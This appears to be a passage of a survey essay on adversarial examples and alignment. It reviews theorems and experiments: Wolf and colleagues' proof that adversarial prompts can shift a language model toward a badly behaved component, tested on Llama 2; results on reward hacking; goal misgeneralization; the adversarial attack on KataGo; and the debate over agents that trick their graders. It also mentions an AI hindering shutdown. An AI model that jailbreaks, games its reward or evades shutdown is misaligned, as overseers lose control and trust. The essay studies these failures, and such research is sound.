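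If no class contains more than half of the images, then at least a fraction 1 − √(π/2) e^(−(η/L)²/2) of all images lie within η of an image with a different label. For η = 2L, that is 83%. Whether 2L is a small change depends on d. If we scale the images so that their average length matches that of the generator's inputs, which is about √d, then with L = 1 the change is about 20% of an image's length when d = 100 and 2% when d = 10,000.

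The proof uses the isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions, in which half-spaces take the place of caps. Given any set of generator inputs with at least half of the probability, nearly all other inputs lie a short step away from it. Because the generator is smooth, a short step in the input changes the image only slightly.

Combining several classifiers would not prevent this. If two classifiers disagree on at most 5% of images and neither assigns more than 45% of images to any one class, then for at least 73% of images there is a single change of length 2L that alters both labels.

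Fawzi and colleagues calculated the limit for a real collection of small colour photographs, using a trained generator with d = 100. For a quarter of the images, a change of 10% of the image's length is enough to alter the label, whatever the classifier. When they tested actual networks, a change of 0.02% was enough for the most fragile quarter of images with a standard network, and 0.2% with an adversarially trained one. The theorem doesn't show whether the limit is loose or these networks are far more fragile than they have to be.

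The theorem applies to any classifier, including people. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if small changes to an image don't alter what people see in it, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a very large d. The theorem's assumption would then be false for real photographs, so it wouldn't show that failures on them are unavoidable. For instance, a separate generator for each class would allow sharp breaks between classes. Like the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, this one counts a change of label even when the new label is correct.

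More recent work makes assumptions about the network instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for a common type of image network with random weights, at any fixed depth and any width. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations. Networks have random weights before training, so the result doesn't rule out that training could remove the adversarial examples.

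### Prompts that shift a language model

The best-known result of this kind for language models concerns prompts rather than distances. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before any prompt, the bad source has weight α and the good one has weight 1 − α. A prompt updates these weights by Bayes' rule, so the bad source's weight goes up if it was more likely than the good one to produce the text so far.

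Suppose α is one in a million and the bad source is twice as likely as the good one to produce each sentence of the prompt. Each sentence then doubles the odds that the prompt came from the bad source.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of the bad source against the good one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| 10 | about 1 to 1,000 |
| 20 | about even |
| 30 | about 1,000 to 1 |

After 30 sentences, the model behaves almost exactly like the bad source. Making α a thousand times smaller would require only ten more sentences.

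The general theorem scores the behaviour in a sentence from −1 to +1 and makes two assumptions. Whatever the prompt, the bad source's next sentence must have an average score of at most γ, a negative number. And text from the bad source must keep providing evidence in its favour, at an average rate of more than β per sentence, where β measures the growth in the natural logarithm of the odds. Then for any small ε there is a prompt of

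(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. In the example β is ln 2, or 0.69, so with ε = 0.001 the formula gives 32 sentences. The proof finds the prompt by sampling text from the bad source itself.

Wolf and colleagues show that several common defences only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the developers sample 1,000 replies and keep the best-behaved one, the attacker in the example needs about ten more sentences. If they put fixed instructions ahead of every prompt, the attacker needs extra text roughly in proportion to the length of the instructions. In a conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for the good source, and the attacker has to outweigh them.

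They tested the theory on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. Nobody can extract the bad source from a real model, so they trained a copy to express disagreeable attitudes and used its text as prompts for the original. From how the original changed, they estimated that about three sentences should be enough to make it express such attitudes too, and the actual number was similar. Their estimates of α for the behaviours they studied ranged from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹³, but these are rough because the copy only stands in for a true component of the model.

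The estimated β was about five times smaller for the model without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training with human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour. In the example, lowering α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ would raise the number of sentences needed for even odds from 10 to 20. If β also became five times as large, only 4 sentences would be needed.

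### Whether a model is such a mixture

In their abstract, Wolf and colleagues claim that the result holds, within their framework, for any behaviour that a model has some probability of showing. But the theorem also requires the mixture to be over whole sequences of text, and the bad source to keep behaving badly after every prompt.

A model that misbehaves at random in one reply out of a million, regardless of what came before, has a nonzero probability of misbehaving that no prompt can increase. The theorem doesn't apply because this model has no persistently bad component. If it had a component with weight 10⁻⁶ that always misbehaved, the probability of ten bad replies in a row would be at least 10⁻⁶, but it is actually 10⁻⁶⁰.

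A standard language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so it has some chance of producing any text. The example shows why that isn't enough to make α positive. Whether α is positive depends on how much bad text in the prompt raises the probability that more will follow.

There is good reason to think that models do this after their initial training, which teaches them to predict text from many authors. An author who has been abusive for twenty sentences will usually be abusive in the twenty-first, and a model that didn't account for this would predict badly. Wolf and colleagues also found that models' internal representations of good and bad statements form separate clusters. The case is less clear after further training, which might teach a model that hostile text from a user has no bearing on how it should reply. The Llama 2 experiment is some evidence that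 further training hadn't fully taught those models this, but it tested only a few behaviours in one family of models.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to cases where the rate of evidence falls towards zero as the prompt gets longer, provided that it doesn't fall too fast. A limit on prompt length would protect the model only if α were extremely small. With odds that double at each sentence, a limit of 1,000 sentences protects the model if α is well below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹.

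### The cost of ruling out disagreement

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how much communication people and AI systems need to agree about an objective. In its model, N agents consider M objectives, each of which assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of up to D possible states of a task. The agents start with different beliefs about which states are likely and exchange messages. Each message lets the receiver rule out the states in which the sender would have sent a different one. The agents agree on an objective when their expected scores for it differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

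For two fully rational agents with unlimited computing power and one objective, on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages are always enough to agree. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the second term is 100 million, while D is 1.1 × 10¹² for states of 40 bits. The dependence on D comes from the agents' different starting beliefs. An earlier theorem that Nayebi cites shows that agents with the same starting beliefs can agree after a number of messages that doesn't depend on D.

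A later version, for the AAAI conference in January 2026, gives lower bounds on the resources needed in the worst case. Any method of communication needs a number of bits at least proportional to the number of objectives, which is infeasible if people's values amount to a separate objective for every state. Under natural assumptions about how the agents communicate, the number of bits is also at least proportional to D. For agents with limited computing power that learn about states by sampling them, the resources needed can grow exponentially with D when the objectives depend on rare events. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion takes about a billion random samples to turn up once. Nayebi concludes that, in practice, no reward function for a large state space is safe everywhere from reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not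 want.

These are worst-case results, and an objective with a simple structure, such as comparing two numbers, can require far fewer resources. Nayebi recommends settling on a small set of objectives and concentrating testing on the states that matter most for safety.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any limit on computing power. It calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if a change of policy that raises the expected value of one never lowers the expected value of the other. When all policies are allowed, the only unhackable pairs are trivial ones, such as two functions that rank every policy in the same order. This is because policies can mix outcomes in any proportion. An imperfect copy of the true objective can rank all the certain outcomes correctly and still rank a gamble above an option that is better under the true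 objective, as in the earlier coin toss example. Designers can avoid this by restricting which policies the system may use or by limiting how hard it optimizes.

No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever do something catastrophic. For any program, one could build an agent that runs it and then causes a catastrophe if the program finishes. A procedure that could always decide whether such an agent is safe could also decide whether any program eventually finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. This result applies only to a procedure that must work for every program with no limit on running time. It doesn't rule out verifying a particular system, or checking what a system does in its first thousand steps. Screening inputs also has limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption,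 that for some models no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

### From a rare error to a reachable one

The geometric theorem for spheres and the mixture theorem for language models use similar formulas, and both imply that making errors rarer protects a system far more against chance failures than against an attacker who searches for them. If the error rate falls from one in a million inputs to one in a trillion, someone who tests at random needs about a trillion tries to see an error instead of about a million. On the 500-dimensional sphere, the same improvement raises the upper bound on the average distance to the nearest error only from about 0.21 to about 0.31. In the mixture example, it raises the number of sentences an attacker needs for even odds from 20 to 40.

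A nearby error can still be hard to find. Gilmer and colleagues point out that finding a network's nearest error is in general NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and their theorem does not provide a method. Wolf and colleagues' theorem is more practical in this respect, because its proof shows how to construct the prompt and because imitating the bad source worked in their experiment.

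None of these results proves that a system must make errors. The sphere theorem assumes an error rate m, and as m approaches zero, its upper bound on the distance to an error grows until it no longer constrains anything. The mixture theorem assumes a positive weight α. Nayebi's lower bounds come closer, since an agent without the resources to rule out every disagreement may well be left with some. But they bound the resources needed for agreement in the worst case and don't show that a particular system disagrees anywhere. The reasons to expect a nonzero error rate have to come from limited capacity and limited data, and the strength of those reasons depends on the objective. The neuron that compares two numbers has an error rate of exactly zero, and no search will find a failing input.

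## The view that adversarial errors are mistakes, not a different objective

Finding an input on which a system fails does not by itself show that the system has the wrong objective. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle wants the patient to recover. An observer couldn't distinguish her from a poisoner by the act alone, but could do so by telling her what was in the bottle, because she would stop. On this view, an input that fools an AI system likewise reveals a limit of its competence.

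The standard model of a rational agent makes the distinction exact. The agent receives an input x and assigns a probability P(s | x) to each possible state s of the world. It then takes the action a for which the sum over all states of

P(s | x) × U(s, a)

is highest, where U scores the result of taking action a in state s. An attacker controls x, and x appears only in P. No choice of input can make U disagree with the base objective if the two agree to begin with.

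In the maze example, let U be the base objective. Suppose there is a real door on the left, which the agent's vision rates as a door with probability 0.9, and a painted wall on the right, which it rates as a door with probability 0.99. The agent goes right and scores 0. Its U was correct, and the error was entirely in its probabilities, P. If robust alignment concerns only U, this agent can be robustly aligned despite the painted wall, and adversarial examples do not make every learned system pseudo-aligned. This argument requires a system that divides into something like P and U, which a trained network may not.

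### Two axes of robustness

Researchers usually measure robustness with one number, the drop in a system's score on the base objective when it leaves its training distribution. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short companion to the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, proposes two axes instead. A system in a new situation may score low because it breaks, which means its capabilities have failed to generalize. It may also get the same low score by competently pursuing something other than the base objective, in which case its capabilities have generalized but its objective has not.

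Robust capabilities are good only if the objective is equally robust. Mikulik suggests that we might prefer some systems to become totally confused in new situations rather than competently pursue the wrong objective. A capable agent with the wrong objective might, for example, hinder attempts to shut it down. He also concedes that there is no obvious way yet to measure the robustness of capabilities and of objectives separately.

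In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in a single agent. They studied an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in a certain order alongside an expert bot that already knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered skilfully around obstacles and followed it, collecting one penalty after another. The second failure led to a lower score, since an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

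Readers who commented on *2-D Robustness* disagreed about what kind of failure adversarial examples are. One gave an image classifier fooled by a picture of a panda as an example of a pure capability failure, because a classifier contains no mesa-optimizer. Another asked why it wasn't a failure of the objective, if the objective is to classify pandas accurately. A third replied that, insofar as it isn't a capability problem, it is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once something optimizes for it. The training loss only measures performance on the training distribution. A network can get a low loss by using features that an attacker can easily change, and the loss does not penalize vulnerability to attack.

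That reply attributes adversarial examples to the loss, which makes them look more like an outer alignment problem, and classifies them as neither mesa-optimization nor inner misalignment. The same commenter thought robots that plan by search were a cleaner example of a capability failure. Engineers write such a robot's reward function by hand, so it can't have changed when the robot does badly in a new place, and the failure comes from a search too weak to find a good plan.

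### Whether the two objectives can be compared

A different objection would make the question about adversarial inputs premature. *An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* argues that the base objective and the mesa-objective apply to different kinds of thing. The base objective is a function f that scores a whole system, while the mesa-objective is a function g that scores candidates in the system's internal search, such as plans. Asking whether f and g agree everywhere is like asking whether a restaurant owner's ranking of cooks is the same as a cook's ranking of dishes. The question has no meaning until someone defines what agreement would be. The post therefore rejects the idea that robust alignment is possible.

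If that is right, it also undermines the impossibility arguments, because an adversarial example can't show that two objectives disagree until someone has defined what it would mean for them to agree. The earlier table avoided this problem because every objective in it scored the same three outcomes, A, B and C.

Several commenters tried to supply the missing definition. One imagined a robot that wants to turn the world into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. Each robot searches over its own actions, so by the post's argument nobody could call their preferences misaligned with each other, which seems absurd. The commenter proposed describing each robot with a utility function over states of the world, which need not exist anywhere inside the robot.

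Another commenter used the system's outputs as the common ground. The owner judges cooks by the dishes they serve, so the ranking of cooks implies a ranking of dishes. Likewise, training usually scores a system m by averaging over tasks x:

f(m) = average over x of u*(x, m(x)),

where u* scores the output m(x) that the system gives on each task. To get a matching function for the mesa-objective, take each possible output and find the highest score that g gives to any internal plan leading to it. Suppose an agent considers two plans that begin with a step to the left, with scores of 7 and 4, and one that begins with a step to the right, with a score of 5. Its mesa-objective then gives 7 to "left" and 5 to "right", and we can compare those numbers with u*.

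A third proposal was to replace g with another function g′ and leave the rest of the system unchanged. If the altered system would do better on f, then g is not fully aligned with f. The commenter admitted that this assumes the system's search procedure can be cleanly separated from what it searches for. A fourth commenter said that one system that plainly does learn its base objective is a small table of action values, much like the one for the corridor of three rooms.

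The post allows that someone might define agreement case by case for particular kinds of base objective. It identifies a real gap in the framework, but the replies show that the gap can be filled, so the post doesn't establish that robust alignment is impossible.

How we fill this gap matters because the two main proposals lead to opposite conclusions about the painted wall. One proposal compares objectives on outputs. The agent's objective assigns 0.99 to going right and 0.9 to going left, while the base objective assigns 0 and 1, so the objectives differ. The other proposal compares them on states of the world, where they are the same because both assign 1 to being at a door and 0 to being anywhere else. People who think adversarial examples refute robust alignment and people who think the examples are irrelevant to it may just be comparing objectives on different domains.

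Anyone who thinks of adversarial errors as mistakes would naturally define objectives over world states, but this requires a translation because, as one commenter noted, a mesa-objective evaluates things in the system's own model of the world. If the agent's internal category "door" has always included walls painted in a certain pattern, then a faithful translation of its objective also assigns those walls a 1, and the disagreement returns.

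### A Go program that loses winning positions

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by completely surrounding it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network has a policy head, which suggests moves, and a value head, which estimates the probability of winning from a position. Before each move, the program uses both in a tree search over possible continuations. It learned by playing against itself.

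The attacker was another program, which could only place stones or pass, like any opponent. Wang and colleagues trained it in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker had no access to the weights of KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position. Its search used the network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker started from random weights and played early, weak versions of KataGo before later ones.

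The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. When Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule that prevented such passes, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They trained a second attacker against the version of KataGo with the rule, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. This attacker lures KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring, then captures the whole group. It also beats the version without the rule, as these results show. A visit is one step of the search, so more visits mean more thorough planning.

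| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it doesn't beat KataGo by playing Go well. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help, so the attack doesn't depend on a single unusual sequence of moves.

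All this fits the view that adversarial errors are mistakes. The rules of Go determine who has won, and KataGo's search looks for moves that lead to a win. For most of a game that it goes on to lose, KataGo puts its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The large differences first appeared at one layer and were confined to a few channels, which is roughly what one would expect from a fault in how the network recognises rings.

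The effect of search is even better evidence. When KataGo searched more, the attacker's win rate fell, so KataGo's behaviour moved towards the objective its developers gave it. If it had acquired the goal of losing ring-shaped groups, more search should have made it better at losing them. The last figure in the table is imprecise, since 36 wins in 50 games are compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 84%, but even 84% is well below 97.3%.

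### When the objective is itself learned

KataGo's case is less simple than it looks because its search usually stops long before the end of the game and relies on the value head to score the positions it reaches. Programmers wrote that search, so KataGo isn't strictly a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, but the value head plays the role of a mesa-objective. On that reading, misjudging a ring is an error in the objective itself.

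The best answer is that the value head only predicts the game's result. When the search reaches the capture, it overrides the earlier estimate, so the system contains a standard by which its own evaluation was wrong. Many AI systems have no such standard. For example, a reward model is a network trained on people's judgements to score a system's outputs, and its scores then stand in for those judgements. If it gives a high score to nonsense, a system that searches for high scores will produce the nonsense, and looking further ahead won't reveal any mistake. People would object, but the system's objective doesn't take that into account.

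*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that learns a transition model, which predicts what will happen after each action, and a reward model, which scores the predicted results. Better predictions would usually reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically biased, better predictions can make the agent's behavior worse, because it plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

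For example, suppose an agent's reward model gives 1 to painted walls and only 0.9 to doors, and its transition model predicts so poorly that the agent reaches its chosen target half the time. After an upgrade to the transition model, it reaches the painted wall every time. An agent with the right reward model and the same poor transition model would reach the door every time after the upgrade. Both agents had a learned component that made errors, but better predictions make the first agent reach the wrong target more reliably and the second reach the right one.

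In the earlier formula, an adversarial example for an agent's vision changes P, whereas one for its reward model changes U. The argument that an attacker can't change the objective assumed that U applies directly to states of the world. But a learned U applies to a representation of those states, and that representation can itself be an adversarial input.

### Features that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) presents evidence that a network may have read the input correctly when it makes an adversarial error, although calling the error a mistake suggests otherwise. In the paper, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the right label, and robust if it stays correlated under the worst change an attacker is permitted to make to the image. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can reverse that correlation.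 Training on labels rewards a network for using both robust and non-robust features.

They tested this by building a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on images made this way and tested it on normal photographs with their correct labels.

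| Training set | Accuracy on small photographs | Accuracy on larger photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class given one fixed wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The small photographs fall into ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most striking because a network that relied on what people see would score close to zero. If every dog in the training set had the label "cat", for example, it would call the dogs in the test set cats. The new network must have learned from the slight alterations, and what it learned also applied to ordinary photographs. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on those images produced a network that was much harder to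 fool.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) concludes that adversarial vulnerability is a "human-centric" phenomenon. A faint pattern that predicts "cat" serves the training objective as well as a pair of ears does. The network did what its developers trained it to do, but by a different rule from the one people use, and an attacker can find images on which the two rules give different answers. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which describes an agent that ignored the coin it was trained to collect, classes both the use of unreliable features and the pursuit of a wrong goal as forms of "competent misgeneralization".

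The rule a system uses to label adversarial images may not be completely alien to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer had given each one. For most of the images, their accuracy was well above chance.

Ilyas and colleagues mention that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit useful features, and a network trained on those does not learn to classify normal images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* also offers a different interpretation of the mislabelled training set, in which the alterations exploit interference between useful features. That would be closer to a malfunction, since the interference comes from how the network stores features and need not match any pattern in the photographs.

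Both mechanisms probably contribute, and a classifier's error alone doesn't show which one caused it. Even the first, in which a network detects faint but predictive patterns that people miss, doesn't give a classifier an objective of its own. But it does give us less reason to hope that adversarial errors will vanish as networks get better at perceiving their inputs, because the network is already perceiving something that people don't.

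### Testing for another end

The two-axis account suggests testing whether the system, on the failing input, acts competently towards some other end. Shah and colleagues offer provisional definitions that make this more precise. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model, without any tuning, can be viewed as pursuing that goal competently. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new situation is capable of the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent only with a different one.

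By this test, the agent with the inverted view has a failure of capability, because it does nothing well. The agent that follows the anti-expert has a failure of objective, because it is good at following. Shah and colleagues found another failure of objective in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher first replied "What's 6?" and, once told, correctly answered 8. It was competently following a rule of asking at least one question.

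KataGo's defeats look like failures of capability, since it shows no competence at any other goal when it loses its ring of stones. It is unclear whether an image classifier's errors are the same kind of failure, because a single wrong label is too little behaviour to show competence at anything.

The painted wall example shows a weakness in the test. The fooled agent walks straight to the wall and avoids every obstacle on the way, just as an agent that valued painted walls would. The standard example of pseudo-alignment is ambiguous in the same way. An agent that heads for red objects may have an objective that rewards redness, or it may have the right objective but falsely believe that red things are doors.

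A second way to separate these cases is to check whether the system changes course when it gets better information. If the agent touches the wall, finds no opening and goes to look for a door, it made a mistake. If it stays where it is, its objective probably includes painted walls. By this standard too, KataGo made mistakes, because it played better when it searched further ahead. The agent with the anti-expert kept following it even though it could observe its penalties and so had the information it needed. That points to a wrong objective, although an agent that had never learned to use penalties would behave the same way.

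Attempts to turn the test into a measurement have run into difficulties. One commenter on Mikulik's post proposed inferring a reward function from a system's behaviour in the new situation, then measuring how much training a fresh system would need to do equally well on it. A large amount would indicate that the original system was competent. But another participant pointed out that if we assume that a poor planner plans perfectly, we mistake its errors for preferences and infer the wrong reward function. Avoiding this requires some outside information about the planner, which the same participant thought people often have, for example from experiments with further training or different prompts.

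In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) give a model the same task at least 30 times and divide its error into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which is not. They interpret bias as the mark of a model that systematically pursues the wrong objective. In their experiments with models from 2025, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, which suggests that many failures on long tasks do not come from pursuing a different objective. A high share of bias is harder to interpret. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,000 games to the ring attack, so its error was almost entirely bias, yet everything else about those games suggests that it was trying to win.

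Mistakes and different objectives may also be hard to tell apart in the systems where the distinction matters most. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that a wrong goal often leads to a capability failure in realistic settings. For example, if an agent that values red objects walks off a ledge to reach one, it may look to us as if it just can't navigate.

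## The view that alignment does not need agreement on every input

Even if an agent's values differ from the intended ones on some inputs, and its failures there are not just factual mistakes, the difference might do no harm, because it matters only if the agent encounters those inputs. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, developed this idea into a general argument in several essays from 2022, including *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. He attributes the apparent need for perfect robustness to one agent design, in which the agent searches for whatever plan a grader scores highest. An agent that valued the right things directly would have no reason to look for inputs on which its values fail.

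### Searching for the highest score

Suppose developers want an AI system to make diamonds. They build a grader, which scores each plan by predicting how many diamonds it will lead to, and an actor, which looks for plans with high scores. Outer alignment then means finding a good enough grader, and inner alignment means getting the actor to pursue the grader's scores. Turner objects that success at inner alignment makes outer alignment almost hopeless. An actor that pursues only high scores will accept a plan that scores well and makes no diamonds, so it is searching for adversarial inputs to the grader, and a more capable actor will be better at finding them.

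He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. At first the two boys behave alike. Then the boy who cares about evaluations starts to notice that his mother's crush on the gym teacher makes her rate plans slightly higher if they involve being near the teacher. If he became superintelligent, he might discover that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted makes his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such a trick.

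The grader can be a formula inside the agent's own planning, or a prediction of what some wise person would say, rather than a physical device that the actor can tamper with. Turner considers a grader made up of enhanced humans who think about each plan for 5,000 years. He argues that among the vast number of long plans, there is one that would impair all their minds and make them give it a huge score. In *Inner and outer alignment*, he says he is 95% confident that such objectives have adversarial inputs unrelated to what the objectives are supposed to measure.

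Turner expects the same trouble with a goal as simple as planting flowers, and concludes that the difficulty comes from the design rather than from the complexity of human values. He thinks the lack of a robust grader for flowers is little evidence of how hard it would be to train an agent that cares about flowers, though someone might take it as a sign that alignment is very hard.

People grade plans too, and Turner doesn't object to that. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is trying to have fun. If his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun, he would be doing what Turner calls grader-optimization.

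### How search turns rare errors into likely ones

The optimizer's curse is the tendency for the highest-rated option to be overrated, and it gets stronger as the number of options grows. Turner emphasises that it comes in degrees. If all the plans are equally good and their ratings have normally distributed errors, the highest-rated of 10 plans is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the highest-rated of 10 million by only about 5.3.

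Rare but enormous errors are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in a million is badly overrated, and a planner always chooses such a plan when it is among the candidates. If the planner draws n candidates at random, it chooses a badly overrated one with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

| Plans considered | Probability of choosing a badly overrated plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
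| 1 million | 0.63 |
| 10 million | 0.99995 |

The grader is the same in every row. If badly overrated plans were a thousand times rarer, the last figure would fall to about 0.01, but it would return to 0.99995 for a planner that considered 10 billion plans. Even a ten-step plan with ten options at each step has 10 billion versions. A planner that considers every possible plan will choose a badly overrated one if any exists. For that planner, safety comes close to requiring that the grader be right on every input, which is the strongest demand in the debate.

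An actor that understands the grader can deliberately construct a plan the grader will overrate, so the danger is greater than it would be if plans were drawn at random. The danger is probably smaller than with random drawing when a planner's ideas mostly resemble things that have worked before.

Quantilization is one way to soften the search. It chooses at random from the top-rated fraction of plans instead of taking the top-rated plan. With 10 million plans, about ten are badly overrated. A random choice from the top 1%, which contains 100,000 plans, picks one of those ten about once in 10,000 times. Turner doubts that this would fix the design. The protection depends on which plans the planner starts with, and he questions whether any cut-off leaves mostly plans that really make lots of diamonds.

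### Values as influences on decisions

Turner instead treats a value as a collection of "shards", which are influences on decisions that are each active in certain situations. A person who values candy might have thousands of them. One makes him reach for candy when he sees it, another makes him plan to get some when he is hungry, and a third makes his mouth water when he hears the word. Without the third, he would still value candy in the ordinary sense. Some changes would matter. If every reference to candy in his mind became a reference to flowers, he would start eating flowers. But he can value candy without any of these shards being right in every conceivable situation.

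Values of this kind still have adversarial inputs. Turner expects that a search for whatever makes a candy-lover's candy-related neurons fire hardest would probably turn up a strange stimulus that isn't candy. The candy-lover is safe because he plans how to get candy and doesn't search for ways to excite those neurons.

Turner gives the example of a man who is kind and altruistic except in one vacation home, where he becomes angry and abusive towards his wife. If the man starts out somewhere else and knows how the house affects him, he will stay away from it and try to get rid of the tendency. He would not meet a standard that requires good behaviour on every input, even if he never entered the house again.

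An agent can avoid dangerous thoughts in the same way if it can predict where its thinking will lead. Suppose an agent that values diamonds considers simulating hostile superintelligences to find better plans. If it expects them to deceive it, it also expects to end up with fewer diamonds, so it works on its manufacturing methods instead. An agent that values only high scores has no such reason to hold back, because being deceived might raise the score.

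This protection holds only if the man knows about the house, disapproves while he is elsewhere of how he behaves there, and isn't lured in by anyone else. An agent can't avoid a failing input it doesn't know about, and attackers look for those inputs. Turner accepts that the boy who values hard work would probably be fooled if someone who wanted him to fail controlled what he saw. The argument therefore covers inputs that an agent might reach through its own planning, but gives much less reassurance about attacks by others.

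A commenter raised a case with no attacker, in which the boy reads some popular neuroscience, decides that brain surgery would make him less distractible, asks a friend to operate, and dies. Turner agreed that this could happen, and said he was claiming only that the boy isn't looking for such errors.

Turner also allows that one value can work against another in the same mind. For example, someone with a taste for luxury might think of buying a golden laptop and justify it as a way to help people by stimulating the economy, so that their altruism favors the purchase too. Turner compares this to motivated reasoning and thinks it should disappear once an agent is smart enough to strike a bargain among its values. If it doesn't, an agent with several values contains something much like an actor and a grader.

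### Reward as a tool for shaping values

The essay *Inner and outer alignment* also denies that the training objective has to express the intended goal. Reward strengthens the computations that came before it by changing the agent's parameters. If developers reward an agent for putting away rubbish, training strengthens the thoughts that led it to do so, which may have been about rubbish rather than reward. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to resemble the statue. On this view, the base objective can be wrong in many situations, and the agent's values don't have to match it.

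His evidence is that humans are the only known generally intelligent minds with human-compatible values, and they didn't get those values by adopting the brain's reward signal as their goal. This shows that good values can develop without perfect agreement, but not how often they would develop in a network that learns from different data by a different algorithm.

### Whether the conflict only moves out of sight

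Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that Turner's real objection is to simple graders that nobody updates and that have to evaluate an enormous space of plans. A grader could consist of a billion patterns, each with its own grade, and it would withstand losing a few of them just as the candy-lover withstands losing one influence. It could also give lower grades to plans that look dubious, regardless of their predicted results.

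Byrnes also argued that direct values don't remove the conflict. A programmer who wants an agent to make diamonds has some idea of what a diamond is. An agent judged by a grader may exploit differences between the programmer's idea and the grader's, and an agent that values diamonds directly may act on differences between the programmer's idea and its own. The programmer would see this as the same kind of exploit, but the agent would see it as a clever way to make diamonds. The agent's wish to avoid errors doesn't prevent this, because the agent decides what counts as an error.

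After talking with Byrnes, Turner put the disagreement down to his own unclear writing. In December 2022 he added a note saying that grader-optimization means the actor optimizes mainly or only for the grader's output, so an agent can use graders in its planning without being a grader-optimizer. This narrows his claim and answers the point about simple graders, but not the one about differing ideas of a diamond. The man in Turner's example can recognise his problem because he disapproves of it when he is outside the house. If the agent in the maze has always counted certain painted walls as doors, it never disapproves of doing so and will see no reason to avoid them.

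### Whether strong selection causes the same trouble anyway

Rohin Shah, lead author on *Goal Misgeneralization*, started from the premise that any useful AI system must select its plans strongly by some standard. He argued that if the standard is slightly off, the selected plans will be bad. In a design with a grader, the actor tricks the grader, and in a design with direct values, the agent pursues the wrong values. Shah asked why the mother in Turner's story wouldn't end up with a boy who values challenges that require hard work, and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. He also didn't think that considering only two or three plans makes an agent safe, since those plans aren't random and something must have selected them.

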